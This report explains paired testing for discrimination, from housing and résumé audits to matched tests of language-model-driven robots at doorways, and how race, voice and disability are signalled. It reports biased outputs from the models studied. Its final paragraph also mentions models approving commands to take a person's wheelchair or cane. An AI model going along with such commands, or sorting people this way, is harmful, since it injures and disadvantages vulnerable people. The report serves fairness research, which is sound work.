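# Paired Testing for Discrimination in the Physical Actions of AI-Driven Robots

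## Background: how paired tests work and how a language model moves a robot

In a paired test for discrimination, researchers send two people, called testers, into the same situation one after the other and compare how each is treated. The testers differ in one protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, and are otherwise as similar as possible. A research programme made up of many paired tests is called an audit study.

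Paired testing began in housing. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) traces it to community audits in American cities in the 1950s. In the 1960s, fair housing groups began using it to expose landlords who turned Black applicants away. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran the first national audit in 1977, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, and has run another about once a decade since. Researchers have also used paired tests on employers, mortgage lenders, insurers and car dealers.

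Robots are a newer subject for paired testing. Some now choose their next action with the help of a language model, which takes in text and returns text, or a vision-language model, which also takes in images. When such a robot shares a corridor with people, its movements can help or hinder them, and may not do so equally for everyone.

A hospital delivery robot bringing linen to a ward reaches a doorway wide enough for one just as a person arrives from the other side. The robot can wait, which lets the person walk through without breaking stride, or go first, which makes the person stop. A paired test runs this scene twice, once with a white visitor and once with a Black visitor of the same age, sex, dress and walking pace. If the robot waits for both visitors, or for neither, the pair is concordant. If it waits for one and goes ahead of the other, the pair is discordant, and the difference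 needs explaining. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026), a survey of robots that use these models to move among people, lists doorways among the standard encounters that simulators offer.

### Why a matched partner stands in

A claim of discrimination is partly a claim about something that did not happen. Saying that the robot went ahead of a visitor because she is Black implies that it would have waited if she had been white, and nobody can observe what it would have done.

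The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a report on research methods, describes the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y_b if the person is Black and Y_w if the same person is white. The effect of discrimination on that person is the difference between Y_b and Y_w. Only one of the two ever occurs, so the difference can't be calculated directly. The report illustrates this with Dr. Seuss's *The Sneetches*, about creatures who enjoy privileges if they have stars on their bellies. A machine in the story adds and removes the stars, so an observer could compare how the same Sneetch is treated with and without one, but researchers can't change a person's race this way.

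Researchers therefore estimate average effects instead of individual ones. In an ordinary experiment, they assign the treatment at random, which tends to balance everything else between the groups, including things nobody thought to measure. The difference between the two group averages is then an unbiased estimate of the average effect. Researchers cannot assign race at random, so they use matching instead. They choose a partner who is similar to the first tester in whatever else might explain a difference in how the two are treated, and use the partner's outcome in place of the outcome they cannot observe.

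Suppose the robot waits in 80 of 100 meetings with white visitors and in 70 of 100 meetings with matched Black visitors. The estimated average effect is ten percentage points, but this doesn't show which of the 30 Black visitors who had to stop at the doorway would have had the robot wait for them had they been white. The estimate also depends on how well the visitors are matched, since matching balances only the traits the researchers thought to include. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) acknowledges that these studies are not true experiments because they lack random assignment.

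Records of ordinary encounters can miss discrimination, partly because people who expect bad treatment act to avoid it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002) gives the example of a borrower who goes to a more expensive lender because he expects the cheaper ones to discriminate. The records show an approved loan but not the premium he paid. A hospital robot's logs could mislead in the same way. If some visitors have learned to hang back from the robot, the logs will show it passing through a clear doorway. Paired testing avoids this problem because testers follow a script that has them walk up to the door, whatever treatment they expect.

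### HUD's 2012 housing study, step by step

The fullest example of the method is the national study that the Urban Institute, a research organisation, carried out for HUD in 2012. The study's report, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), describes 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 with landlords and rental agents and 3,209 with agents selling homes. For each test, the researchers picked an advertisement at random from recent listings. Two trained testers of the same sex and similar age, one white and the other Black, Hispanic or Asian, then contacted the landlord or agent about that home. Both presented finances that plainly qualified them for it, and each independently wrote down what happened.

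The preceding round, in 2000, used a protocol designed to keep the two visits alike. A local coordinator called ahead to check that the home was still available, then filled in a form that gave both testers equivalent household and financial profiles and put their visits in random order. Immediately after leaving, each tester completed standard forms that recorded details such as the waiting time and the documents the agent handed over. Only the central research team, not the coordinator, compared the two visits.

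In 2012 the testers went through three stages. They tried to make an appointment by telephone or e-mail, those who got one asked the agent in person which homes were available, and those who heard of at least one asked to see it. Earlier rounds had recorded treatment only from the in-person visit onward, on the reasoning that an agent might not know a caller's race. Critics had objected that agents could be screening people by voice and name, which those rounds would have missed because a paired test can find a difference only at the stages where someone records the outcome.

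Over all three stages together, Turner and colleagues found these differences from equally qualified white testers:

| Testers | Rental units told about | Rental units shown | Homes for sale told about | Homes for sale shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | no significant difference | no significant difference |
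| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

The result of a paired test can depend heavily on which outcome it measures. Agents almost never refused minority renters an appointment that they gave to the white partner, so a study that counted only refusals would have found roughly equal treatment. The gap was in how many homes the agents mentioned. Similarly, a test of robots that counted only collisions would probably find very little, because robots rarely collide with anyone, and it would miss a robot that regularly made some people stand aside.

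In one rental test, a white tester asked about a two-bedroom apartment, and the agent showed the tester that unit and a one-bedroom. Two hours later, a Hispanic tester visited the same office and was told that nothing was available. The agent may have discriminated, but Turner and James point out that another customer can rent an apartment between two visits, or an agent may be in a hurry to get home. In about half of all paired in-person rental visits, one tester was told about more units than the other, but white testers were favoured over Black testers only nine percentage points more often than the reverse. Much of the difference between any two visits is chance, so researchers subtract the share of pairs that favour the minority tester from the share that favour the white tester.

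Turner and colleagues think their figures probably understate total discrimination. Testers cannot legally file false applications, so the tests end before the lease or the mortgage. The testers were also unusually good prospects, and other research suggests that agents discriminate more when an applicant's qualifications are marginal. Similarly, a difference is more likely to appear at a doorway when the robot and the person arrive together and the robot could reasonably either stop or go first. If the person is already halfway through, any competent robot stops, whoever the person is.

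### From live testers to written applications

Live testers give an audit its strength but are also its main weakness. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) collects the objections to sending actors to job interviews. Researchers match each pair on height, weight, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and train them for days, yet the two people still differ in many ways that an employer may notice. The testers also know what the study is about and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the result they expect. Because live testing is expensive, studies use few pairs, and one badly matched pair can determine the overall result.

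Their solution was a correspondence study, an audit that uses résumés instead of live applicants. They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names, and moved Boston careers to Chicago and Chicago careers to Boston so that no actual applicant would be recognisable. They then sorted the altered résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. For each newspaper advertisement they usually sent four résumés, two from each pool, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively African-American name. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 advertisements with 4,870 résumés and counted the employers' calls and e-mails.

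Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American names. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that a white name increased callbacks as much as about eight more years of experience would. Stronger résumés also helped applicants with white names much more, raising their callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent, while the rate for African-American names rose only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent.

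The study improved on live audits by sending out the same résumé sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so the applicant's experience, manner or clothing could not explain the gap. Because researchers can randomly assign a name to a résumé, but cannot randomly assign a person's race, the study was a true experiment on the effect of the name.

The résumé design measures only callbacks, which, as Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge, are a long way from jobs or wages. Some employers may also have missed the racial meaning of the names. The design cannot show how applicants are treated in person, such as whether an interviewer keeps one candidate waiting or cuts another short. This limit is tolerable in a hiring study, since an applicant who gets no callback never reaches the interview, but it is more serious in a test of robots' physical conduct.

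A test of a language model can improve on a résumé test in one respect, because the same decision-maker can judge both versions with no memory of the other. The tester writes a description of the doorway, changes only the word that gives the person's race, and presents each version separately to the same model. Chance can still affect the result, since a model can give different answers to the same input. The test also produces only a written answer. Whether a robot whose model answers "wait" holds back at the door depends on the system that turns the answer into wheel movement.

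### How a language model moves a robot

Cai and colleagues divide that machinery into a vision-language model that interprets the scene, a planner and controller that move the robot, and a bridge that converts the model's output into a form the planner can use. In the doorway example, the steps are as follows.

The robot's camera takes a picture, while other sensors, often laser scanners or depth cameras, measure distances. The picture goes to the model along with a written instruction, or prompt. In many systems the model first describes the scene in words. *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (Xiao and Yamasaki, 2026) includes examples from the datasets that researchers use to train and test such models. The text of one example begins with a description of a person in black crossing the robot's path. It then gives a prediction that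 the person will keep walking and block the way, an explanation that the robot must adjust its route, and an action, which is to turn right. The description could include any other visible trait just as it includes clothing, and that trait would then be part of the model's reasoning.

The system then chooses an action, and designs differ in how they involve the model in that choice. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, SayCan, before reporting its own discrimination tests. In SayCan, the robot has a fixed list of actions, and the language model estimates how likely each one is to advance the task. In the doorway, the list might be "wait" and "proceed". Another design computes several collision-free paths, draws them on the camera image and has the model pick the one that best suits the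 social situation. In a third, VLM-Social-Nav, the model only recommends a movement. The software converts the recommendation into a penalty for departing from it, which the planner weighs against other considerations.

The model's choice can change with instructions unrelated to the scene. Xiao and Yamasaki tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 60 images. With a plain prompt, it chose the same action as the annotators half the time. When the prompt also told it to explain its reasoning and compete against humans, it matched them 63 percent of the time. Both halves of a paired test must therefore use exactly the same prompt.

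The planner does the last part of the work. In the general scheme that Cai and colleagues set out, it considers the movements open to the robot over the next few moments and selects the one with the lowest total cost. In simplified form:

cost = w₁ × (lack of progress to the goal) + w₂ × (collision risk) + w₃ × (social inappropriateness) + w₄ × (departure from the model's suggestion)

with two further terms for how natural and how readable the motion is. The weights w set how much each consideration counts, and the bridge can alter them in the light of what the model has said. Some limits are absolute. The planner discards any path that would bring the robot closer than a minimum distance to any nearby person, whatever the model recommends. This narrows the room for discrimination without closing it. A model with a bias could not steer the robot into someone so long as the limit held and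 the sensors registered the person. It could still tip the balance between waiting and going, since both can respect the minimum distance. And where the model's opinion is one cost among several, a slight difference in its scores for two visitors may change nothing at all, or may be just enough to send the robot through.

The parts of this chain also run at different speeds. A vision-language model can take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds to answer, while a controller typically updates ten or more times a second. The controller keeps using the latest answer until a new one arrives. If the model takes two seconds, a controller that updates ten times a second will adjust the steering about twenty times based on one reading of the scene, while the visitor takes two or three steps.

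The person at the door cannot see any of this. The video study *Walking with Robots* (2026) includes a cleaning robot that stopped in front of passengers in an airport hall. They could not tell whether it was giving way. When they began to walk around it, it started moving again, into the new path of a mother and child, who had to hurry to get past. The robot had stopped without yielding. Similarly, a robot that pauses at a doorway but moves again as the visitor steps forward has hardly waited for the visitor.

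### Models that output motor commands

Some newer systems have no separate planner. Instead, a vision-language-action model takes in images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements directly. RT-2, an early example, represents movements as text tokens, the units a language model outputs, so one network can learn from both web pages and recordings of robots.

Google DeepMind's current robots use both kinds of model. In the version that Google DeepMind (2025) described, a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, planned the task and passed each step in ordinary language to an action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, which carried it out. Their successors appeared on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes an action model that controls an entire humanoid, including a hand with 22 independently moving joints, and a reasoning model,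 ER 2, that plans tasks lasting several minutes. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers can also register a robot's existing navigation functions as tools for ER 2 to call, and demonstrates this with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

The two designs give a tester different evidence in a paired test. When a reasoning model calls a navigation function, it leaves a record that shows whether the model chose to wait for one visitor and proceed ahead of the other. An action model may leave only a stream of motor commands, so the tester has to infer the choice from how the robot moved. Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. In that system, a vision-language model is already involved in deciding whether to stop for someone, which is most of what happens at the hospital doorway.

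Robots can handle doorways without a language model. The robot in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) presses the button of an automatic door and drives through, and a fixed rule interrupts it whenever its camera software detects a person within a set zone. When someone walked through the doorway during its approach, it stopped and backed away in all but one trial. The rule does not depend on who the person is, but the detector that triggers it may work better for some people than for others. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A paired test at the door would also pick up that difference, but it could not by itself show whether the robot went first because the detector missed the visitor or because a language model sent it ahead after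 the visitor was detected.

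## Building the pair: how group membership is signalled

A robot can treat two visitors differently because of their race only if it receives some sign of race. Researchers who build a paired test choose that sign. They can state the visitor's group in the prompt, give the visitor a name, alter a face in the camera image, play a voice, put a figure in a simulator or send a real person to the doorway. The methods that give researchers more control are usually less realistic. A researcher who types a description can keep every other word the same, but delivery robots don't receive typed descriptions of the people they meet. A live tester gives the robot everything it would normally sense, but can't approach the door in exactly the same way each time.

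| Signal | What researchers can hold identical | What changes along with it | Does a deployed robot receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated description | Every other word of the scenario | The emphasis that comes from mentioning the trait at all | Only if an earlier step in its software writes one |
| Name | The rest of the text | Apparent class, age and familiarity | Only if it reads badges, bookings or delivery lists |
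| Edited image | Background, pose, distance, lighting | Editing flaws, sometimes hair or apparent age | Yes, if a vision-language model sees the camera picture |
| Synthetic voice | The words | Clarity, naturalness, the individual speaker | Only if it has a microphone and passes speech to the model |
| Simulated body | Path, speed, moment of arrival | How realistically each body looks and moves | Only as an imitation of what its sensors would record |
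| Live tester | Script, clothing, approximate pace | Everything else that differs between two people | Yes |

### Words and names

Stating group membership in a written description allows the closest match between the two versions in a pair. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to describe 3,346 street photographs of pedestrians about to cross in front of a car. They discarded descriptions that implied the driver had to stop, leaving 3,157. They then added a detail about the pedestrian to each description, for example that the person was blind, Sikh or a teenager, and asked text models whether the car should stop. They also kept a version of every scenario with nothing added.

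The plain version matters because people rarely mention that a pedestrian is white or able-bodied, and a model may react to the unusual mention itself. Comparing "a Black visitor" with "a visitor" would mix the effect of race with the effect of mentioning it. A test should compare "a Black visitor" with "a white visitor", and use the plain version to measure the effect of mentioning race. Word choice can matter too. Yoldas and colleagues deliberately included labels that many people find offensive, such as "old" beside "older adult" and "normal" beside "nondisabled", to see whether the wording changed the decision. If two words for the same group produce different actions, the test has partly measured a response to wording.

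An added detail can also clash with the scene. All four text models stopped less often for a pedestrian described as paralysed. That may be discrimination, or the models may treat "paralysed" as meaning that the person cannot step into the road, whatever the rest of the description says. In a doorway scenario, the test writer can avoid this ambiguity by describing how the person moves, for instance by writing that a visitor with paralysis is driving a powered wheelchair towards the door.

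Whether this applies to a working robot depends on its software. The model that captioned the photographs mentioned the pedestrian's gender unprompted, 203 times for men and 55 times for women, and the researchers had to delete these mentions by hand. A robot that captions the scene before choosing an action would sometimes produce similar descriptions. Before relying on stated descriptions, researchers should run the robot's own captioning step on ordinary pictures and count how often it mentions race, disability or age unprompted.

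Names signal group membership less directly. Wasow and Sen (2025) report in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* that about 90 percent of people with the surname Washington and 75 percent of those named Jefferson are Black, while 98 percent of Yoders are white. But people may not associate a name with the group that most often bears it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, recounts that Bertrand and Mullainathan took candidate names for their résumés from birth certificates and then surveyed people about which race each name suggested. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names, because respondents did not perceive them as such.

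A name also signals more than race. Readers may guess from it how old someone is or how well off their parents were, and some names appear far more often than others in a language model's training text. Using several names per group, varied in apparent class, helps to separate these effects from the effect of race. This hardly matters for the hospital robot, which encounters strangers at a doorway and isn't given their names, but it would matter for a robot that escorts patients to appointments from a list.

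### Faces

For a robot with a camera, the ideal pair would be two versions of one photograph of the doorway, with only the visitor's face and skin altered. Yoldas and colleagues could not readily obtain photographs of one place under identical conditions with pedestrians who differed only in group, so they used a different design for models that take images. They showed each model ordinary street scenes and asked whether the pedestrian intended to cross and whether the car had to stop to let them. They then asked, in separate questions, whether to stop and which group the pedestrian belonged to, and compared the model's stopping decisions across the groups it had guessed. This design involves no pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that other features of the scene may influence the result.

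In *You Have a Face for Radio*, Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) made a true swap, though for speech recognition instead of movement. They borrowed the matched-guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear the same speech from what appear to be different speakers. They used software to animate photographs of 500 people, 100 from each of five ethnic groups and half of them women, so that every face's lips followed each of 150 voice recordings, producing 75,000 videos. Two models then transcribed the speech with access to the video.

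The number of errors varied with the face, even though each recording sounded the same under every face. The largest gap was 4.05 errors per hundred words, between Indian and Asian men's faces over Indian-accented speech. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had smaller gaps, with a difference of 1.19 errors per hundred words between Indian and white men's faces over the same recordings. Nachesa and colleagues also found some differences with motionless faces, so the lip animation cannot fully explain the gaps.

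Two features of this design would also be useful in a test at a doorway. First, each combination of ethnicity and gender had 50 faces, so one unusual photograph could not decide the result, as it could if researchers compared a single Black face with a single white one. Second, every face went through the same software. If researchers edit a photograph of a white visitor to make a Black one and leave the original untouched, only one picture will contain editing flaws, so both should be processed with the editor.

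### Voices and accents

Some models now take in sound directly. If a visitor says "excuse me, can I get past?" to a robot using one of these models, the model receives information about the speaker from the voice that a transcript would leave out.

For *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), Holtermann, Bui and colleagues collected 1,370 audio samples in which a man and a woman of similar age and accent spoke the same words. They asked eight audio models to choose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", best described the speaker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of getting the male-stereotyped job were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. When the researchers gave the same model the words as text, with a man's or a woman's name in front, the ratio was only about 1.3. A robot that responds to speech could therefore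 pass a test that uses names and still discriminate by voice.

The evidence on accent is mixed. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared three speech models' answers to the same questions, asked in voices cloned from speakers with six English accents. When a language model rated each answer separately for helpfulness, accent made no significant difference overall. In head-to-head comparisons, however, answers to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142, excluding ties. Eighteen human raters, who did not know which accent had prompted which answer, also judged the answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly less helpful than those to American ones. The answers stayed polite but were vaguer.

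By contrast, *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found them relatively robust to demographic factors, but much more sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the options. The task may explain some of the disagreement, because a question with one right answer leaves less room for a model to help one speaker less than another. In *VIBE* (2026), which used recordings of real speakers, accent differences were also largest when the models gave advice. The models ranked similarly for accent bias on two collections of recordings, with a correlation of 0.76, so the differences between models are unlikely to be due to the particular speakers. None of these experiments involved a robot that had to move, and a choice between waiting and going is as constrained as a multiple-choice question.

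Cloning holds the words constant but may weaken the accent. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Their 67 listeners thought the clones of accented speakers were less like the originals than the clones of standard speakers were. Clones were also easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speech. A test that uses cloned accents could therefore miss bias that a real speaker would face. The automatic measures of voice similarity they tried showed no such difference between the two groups once they allowed for how much each speaker's own voice varied, so software is a poor check for this problem.

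"The same accent" is also hard to define across speakers. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* acknowledges that accents lie on a continuum, so a synthetic "Indian accent" is only one point on it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had only one voice for each combination of accent and gender, and they accept that they cannot fully separate the accent from the individual speaker or from flaws in the synthesis. Recording several real speakers per accent would address much of this, but the timing would be less exact.

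### Bodies

In a simulator, researchers can change a figure's skin or clothing while keeping the path, speed and moment of arrival of its approach to the door the same. However, the robot's camera software is then processing a rendered figure, which it may handle differently from a person. Live testers avoid this problem, but researchers then face the same difficulties in matching two people that employment researchers did.

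Disability makes the pair even harder to match because it often changes the movement itself. A wheelchair user sits lower than a walking visitor, so the camera finds the face in a different place. The chair is wider than a pair of legs and reflects a laser scanner's beam differently. Its user may need a straighter line through the door and may be unable to reach past a stationary robot to the door button. A simulator that slides a seated figure along a walking person's path keeps the movement identical but leaves out much of what using a wheelchair at a doorway involves.

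### Can a test change race alone?

Besides these practical difficulties, paired testing raises the theoretical question of what a test changes, since researchers cannot change a person's race.

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose that the cause under study is the perception of race. The study's starting point is then the moment the decision-maker perceives the person, and anything earlier is background. In the doorway example, that would be when the robot first registers the visitor. Weinberger objects that a study often cannot identify the perceiver or the moment of perception, and does not need to. For example, nobody knows how many people read each résumé in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. Likewise, a tester may not know whether the robot's person detector, its captioning step or the model that picks the action responded to the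 visitor's skin colour.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, instead treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, name, neighbourhood and dialect, some of which researchers can change. This allows two study designs. One exposes a decision-maker to a racial cue, such as a name on a résumé, and measures the response. The other compares people within one racial group who differ in a single element. The within-group design is useful for testing a robot with a camera because it can help identify the cause of a disparity. If the robot waits less often for darker-skinned Black visitors than for lighter-skinned ones, poor image contrast is a plausible cause. If skin tone makes no difference but a stated description does, the language model is the more likely source.

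Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, thinks this approach misdescribes race. On her account, race is a system of social meanings that slavery, segregation and immigration law built up over centuries, and it affects how people read everything else about a person. A high school diploma on two résumés is formally the same credential, but employers who know how unequal American schools are may read it differently under a Black applicant's name. In her view, then, two candidates cannot be identical except for race. She compares trying to create such a pair to isolating the effect of being Germany instead of Uruguay after removing each country's history, language and institutions. She thinks Sen and Wasow's account of race as a bundle of sticks has the same problem, because it assumes that each stick would have the same effect outside the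 bundle.

The point applies to robots too. Suppose both visitors at the doorway wear the same hooded sweatshirt. If the model's training text and images link hoods with danger more strongly when the wearer is a Black man, matching the sweatshirts does not match their effect on the model.

Kohler-Hausmann still calls audits important, and thinks they can provide evidence of discrimination because most people already agree that applicants with the credentials used in them ought to get the same response. The judgement of unfairness comes from that agreement, which no experimental design can supply.

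Weinberger replies that a test can change a signal that reliably tracks race, and measure the response to it, without claiming to have changed race. He uses Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society where commoners must step off the pavement for royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks. Dressing a commoner in a cape and watching who steps aside is a good way to find out whether people on that pavement treat royals and commoners differently, even though an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would fail to understand royalty.

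The doorway poses nearly the same problem, and there the reply seems right. A hospital visitor presents no credentials for the robot to interpret. Her position and speed should decide who goes first, so there is little that race could legitimately change. The remaining dispute is about how much to claim. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) criticize researchers who define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and then equate that with the legal wrong of disparate treatment. A careful tester would report that the robot waited less often when the edited picture showed a darker-skinned visitor. The tester can claim more if a second signal, such as a stated description, has the same effect, because the two signals are unlikely to have the same side effects.

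### When the right action differs

Race and religion should never affect who goes first through a door, but using a wheelchair sometimes should affect what the robot does, and then identical treatment is the wrong standard. Researchers cannot infer the right standard from a test's design, as an example from Kohler-Hausmann shows. A man and a woman go to job interviews with the same résumé and in identical skirts. If fewer employers hire the man, whether that is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks workplaces may fairly expect men and women to wear.

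At the doorway, suppose that a walking visitor needs two seconds to get through and a wheelchair user needs five. A robot that waits exactly three seconds for everyone lets the walker pass and then drives into the wheelchair user's path. A robot that waits until the doorway is clear gives the two people different waits and serves both. Fair treatment here is better defined by the result for the person:

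extra delay = time to get through with the robot there − time the same person needs with no robot

The wheelchair user's extra delay should be no longer than the walking visitor's. The definition also needs a minimum clearance suited to each person, because a robot can avoid causing delay by squeezing past a footrest. Wheelchair users are better judges than engineers of how much clearance they need. Each visitor must also be able to tell what the robot is about to do, so a "go ahead" signal cannot rely only on a light, which a blind visitor can't see, or only on a chime, which a deaf visitor can't hear.

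Whom a tester is paired with matters as much as which outcome is measured. Weinberger discusses a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. He lost his job because of his sex if he is compared with a woman married to a man, but not if he is compared with a woman married to a woman, who would also have been fired. The facts of the case don't determine which comparison to use. For a wheelchair user, it makes sense to test two pairs. Pairing them with a walking visitor shows whether both get through equally well. Pairing them with a visitor pushing a luggage trolley, as wide and as slow as the wheelchair, shows whether the robot responds to the disability or just to width and speed. If the robot waits for the trolley but not for the wheelchair, neither width nor speed explains the difference. If it cuts off both, it handles slow, wide traffic badly, which still harms wheelchair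 users but in a different way.

Researchers therefore need to divide up disability before testing begins. Yoldas and colleagues group wheelchair users, blind people, autistic people and people with ADHD as one category. A doorway robot may need to act differently for a wheelchair user or a blind visitor. It has no evident reason to act differently for someone described as having ADHD, so the standard for race applies in that case. Age falls in between. An older visitor may walk slowly, but so may a young visitor on crutches, and the robot should respond to pace rather than age. Researchers should write down the acceptable actions for every version of the scenario before they see any results. Otherwise they can excuse almost any difference afterwards as an accommodation.

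### Checking that the signal arrived

A robot may treat both visitors alike because it does not discriminate, or because it did not detect the difference between them. The same ambiguity arose with human agents in HUD's 2012 housing study. Turner and colleagues had three coders judge each tester's race or ethnicity from the tester's name and a recording of their speech, the information an agent has over the telephone. Three other judgements also used a photograph, to approximate a meeting in person.

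Refused appointments had looked negligible on average, but the checks showed that Black and Asian renters whose race was readily identifiable from name and speech were significantly more likely to be refused than minority renters whom the coders took for white. In person, identifiable Black, Hispanic and Asian renters also saw fewer homes. The coders could not randomly assign identifiability, so testers who were easy to identify may have differed in other ways, such as the strength of their accents.

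Rose (2022) argues that discrimination research in general should measure this "first stage", meaning how far the perceived identities of the people under comparison really differ. The arithmetic shows how much it can matter. If the robot's behaviour depends only on whether it registers a visitor as Black, then

measured gap = (share of Black visitors registered as Black − share of white visitors registered as Black) × true difference in treatment

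Suppose the robot waits ten percentage points less often for anyone it classifies as Black. If it classifies 70 percent of Black visitors and 10 percent of white visitors as Black, the test will show a gap of only six points.

The robot equivalent of the housing check would start with human coders who see only what the robot's model received. They would view the camera frame from the distance at which the robot had to decide, not the sharp portrait used to make the edit. If the system writes a caption, separate coders should read the caption alone. If people can't tell the two visitors apart by group from the same input, the signal is probably too weak to test anything.

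Next, researchers can ask the model about the person's race. They should do this in a fresh session after the trial, because asking before the doorway decision would put race into the scenario. Holtermann and colleagues did something similar with voices. The models identified speakers as male or female with 36 to 99 percent accuracy, and those that did it poorly showed almost no stereotyping, while the accurate ones showed much more. This closely parallels the housing result, although the accurate models also tended to be larger and more capable, which might itself affect stereotyping.

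However, a model's answer is an imperfect check, because a model that fails to name the group may still have detected the signal. The three speech models that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested identified the accent correctly in only 35 of 180 attempts, barely better than chance, and nearly always answered "American". Yet raters found differences in the help the models gave speakers with different accents. A model may also decline to answer, as GPT-4o did when Yoldas and colleagues asked it about pedestrians' gender and ethnicity. Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can train a small classifier on them to test whether they encode the group, though even if they do, the model may not use that information.

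Removing the signal gives a further check that does not depend on the model's answers. Weinberger describes a study by Grogger and Ridgeway that compared police traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers were using race. Researchers can do much the same with the doorway pictures by blurring the face and any visible skin in both and rerunning the test. Any difference that remains came from something else in the pictures.

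## What matched tests of robot and vehicle models have found

Most matched tests of robots so far have tested written answers. Researchers put a label such as "blind" or "Muslim" into a short text about a robot or a car, have a language model choose what the machine should do, then repeat the test with a different label. Azeem and colleagues did this for robots at work and at home, and Yoldas and colleagues did it for a car approaching a pedestrian. In both studies, the labels greatly changed some models' choices. How much of that change is discrimination depends on how each test worked.

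### Choosing an action by probability

Azeem and colleagues wrote each task as an unfinished sentence with a fixed list of endings. In one task, the model chose whether a robot would stay close to, at a moderate distance from, or far away from a person described as, for example, German. The researchers replaced "German" with roughly 80 other descriptions, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. In other tasks, the model chose the robot's facial expression, how far to trust a co-worker, how urgently to rescue someone, or how great a security risk a person posed.

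A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so the researchers didn't need it to write an answer. They read off the probability of each ending and took the likeliest as the robot's action:

action = the option a for which p(a | sentence) is highest

The same sentence always produces the same probabilities, so one run per description was enough. The method follows SayCan, which also factors in whether the robot can carry out each action. Azeem and colleagues ran the test without moving a robot and assumed that a robot could carry out all the actions equally well.

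Comparing a model's probabilities can reveal differences that don't appear in the robot's actions. Suppose a model gives "wait" a probability of 0.9 when a white visitor is at the hospital doorway and 0.6 when the visitor is Black. The robot waits for both, so a test that counts only actions finds no difference, even though the probabilities differ by 30 percentage points. These two visitors would have the same experience, but the gap is a sign that the robot might wait for only one of them in a slightly different scene where waiting is less clearly right.

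The discrimination tests covered two models that are now old, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The 2024 preprint gives these results for the least favourable options:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's facial expression | Sadness for people described as Palestinian, blind, mute, paralysed or amputees | Disgust for Iraqi, Christian, Muslim and Jewish people; fear for Arab people |
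| Distance the person would prefer: far | Likeliest option only for autistic people | Likeliest option for atheist and Jewish people |
| Trust: low | Probability above 0.7 for "mute" and "gypsy" | About 0.35 for almost everyone; above 0.5 for "man" and "adult" |
| Security risk: high | Near 0 on average; about 0.5 for Iraqi people | About 0.4 on average; at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people |
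| Rescue priority: low | About 0.1 on average; at least 0.7 for white, atheist, able-bodied and cisgender people | About 0.4 on average; at least 0.7 for cisgender men |

The *International Journal of Social Robotics* later published the study. In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, Lindahl (2025) presents it as an evaluation of how robots behave and repeats the finding about disgust, although that finding is a probability that Mistral 7B assigned to a word. Lindahl also describes separate safety tests that did not compare matched people. In those tests, models approved commands such as taking away a person's wheelchair or cane.

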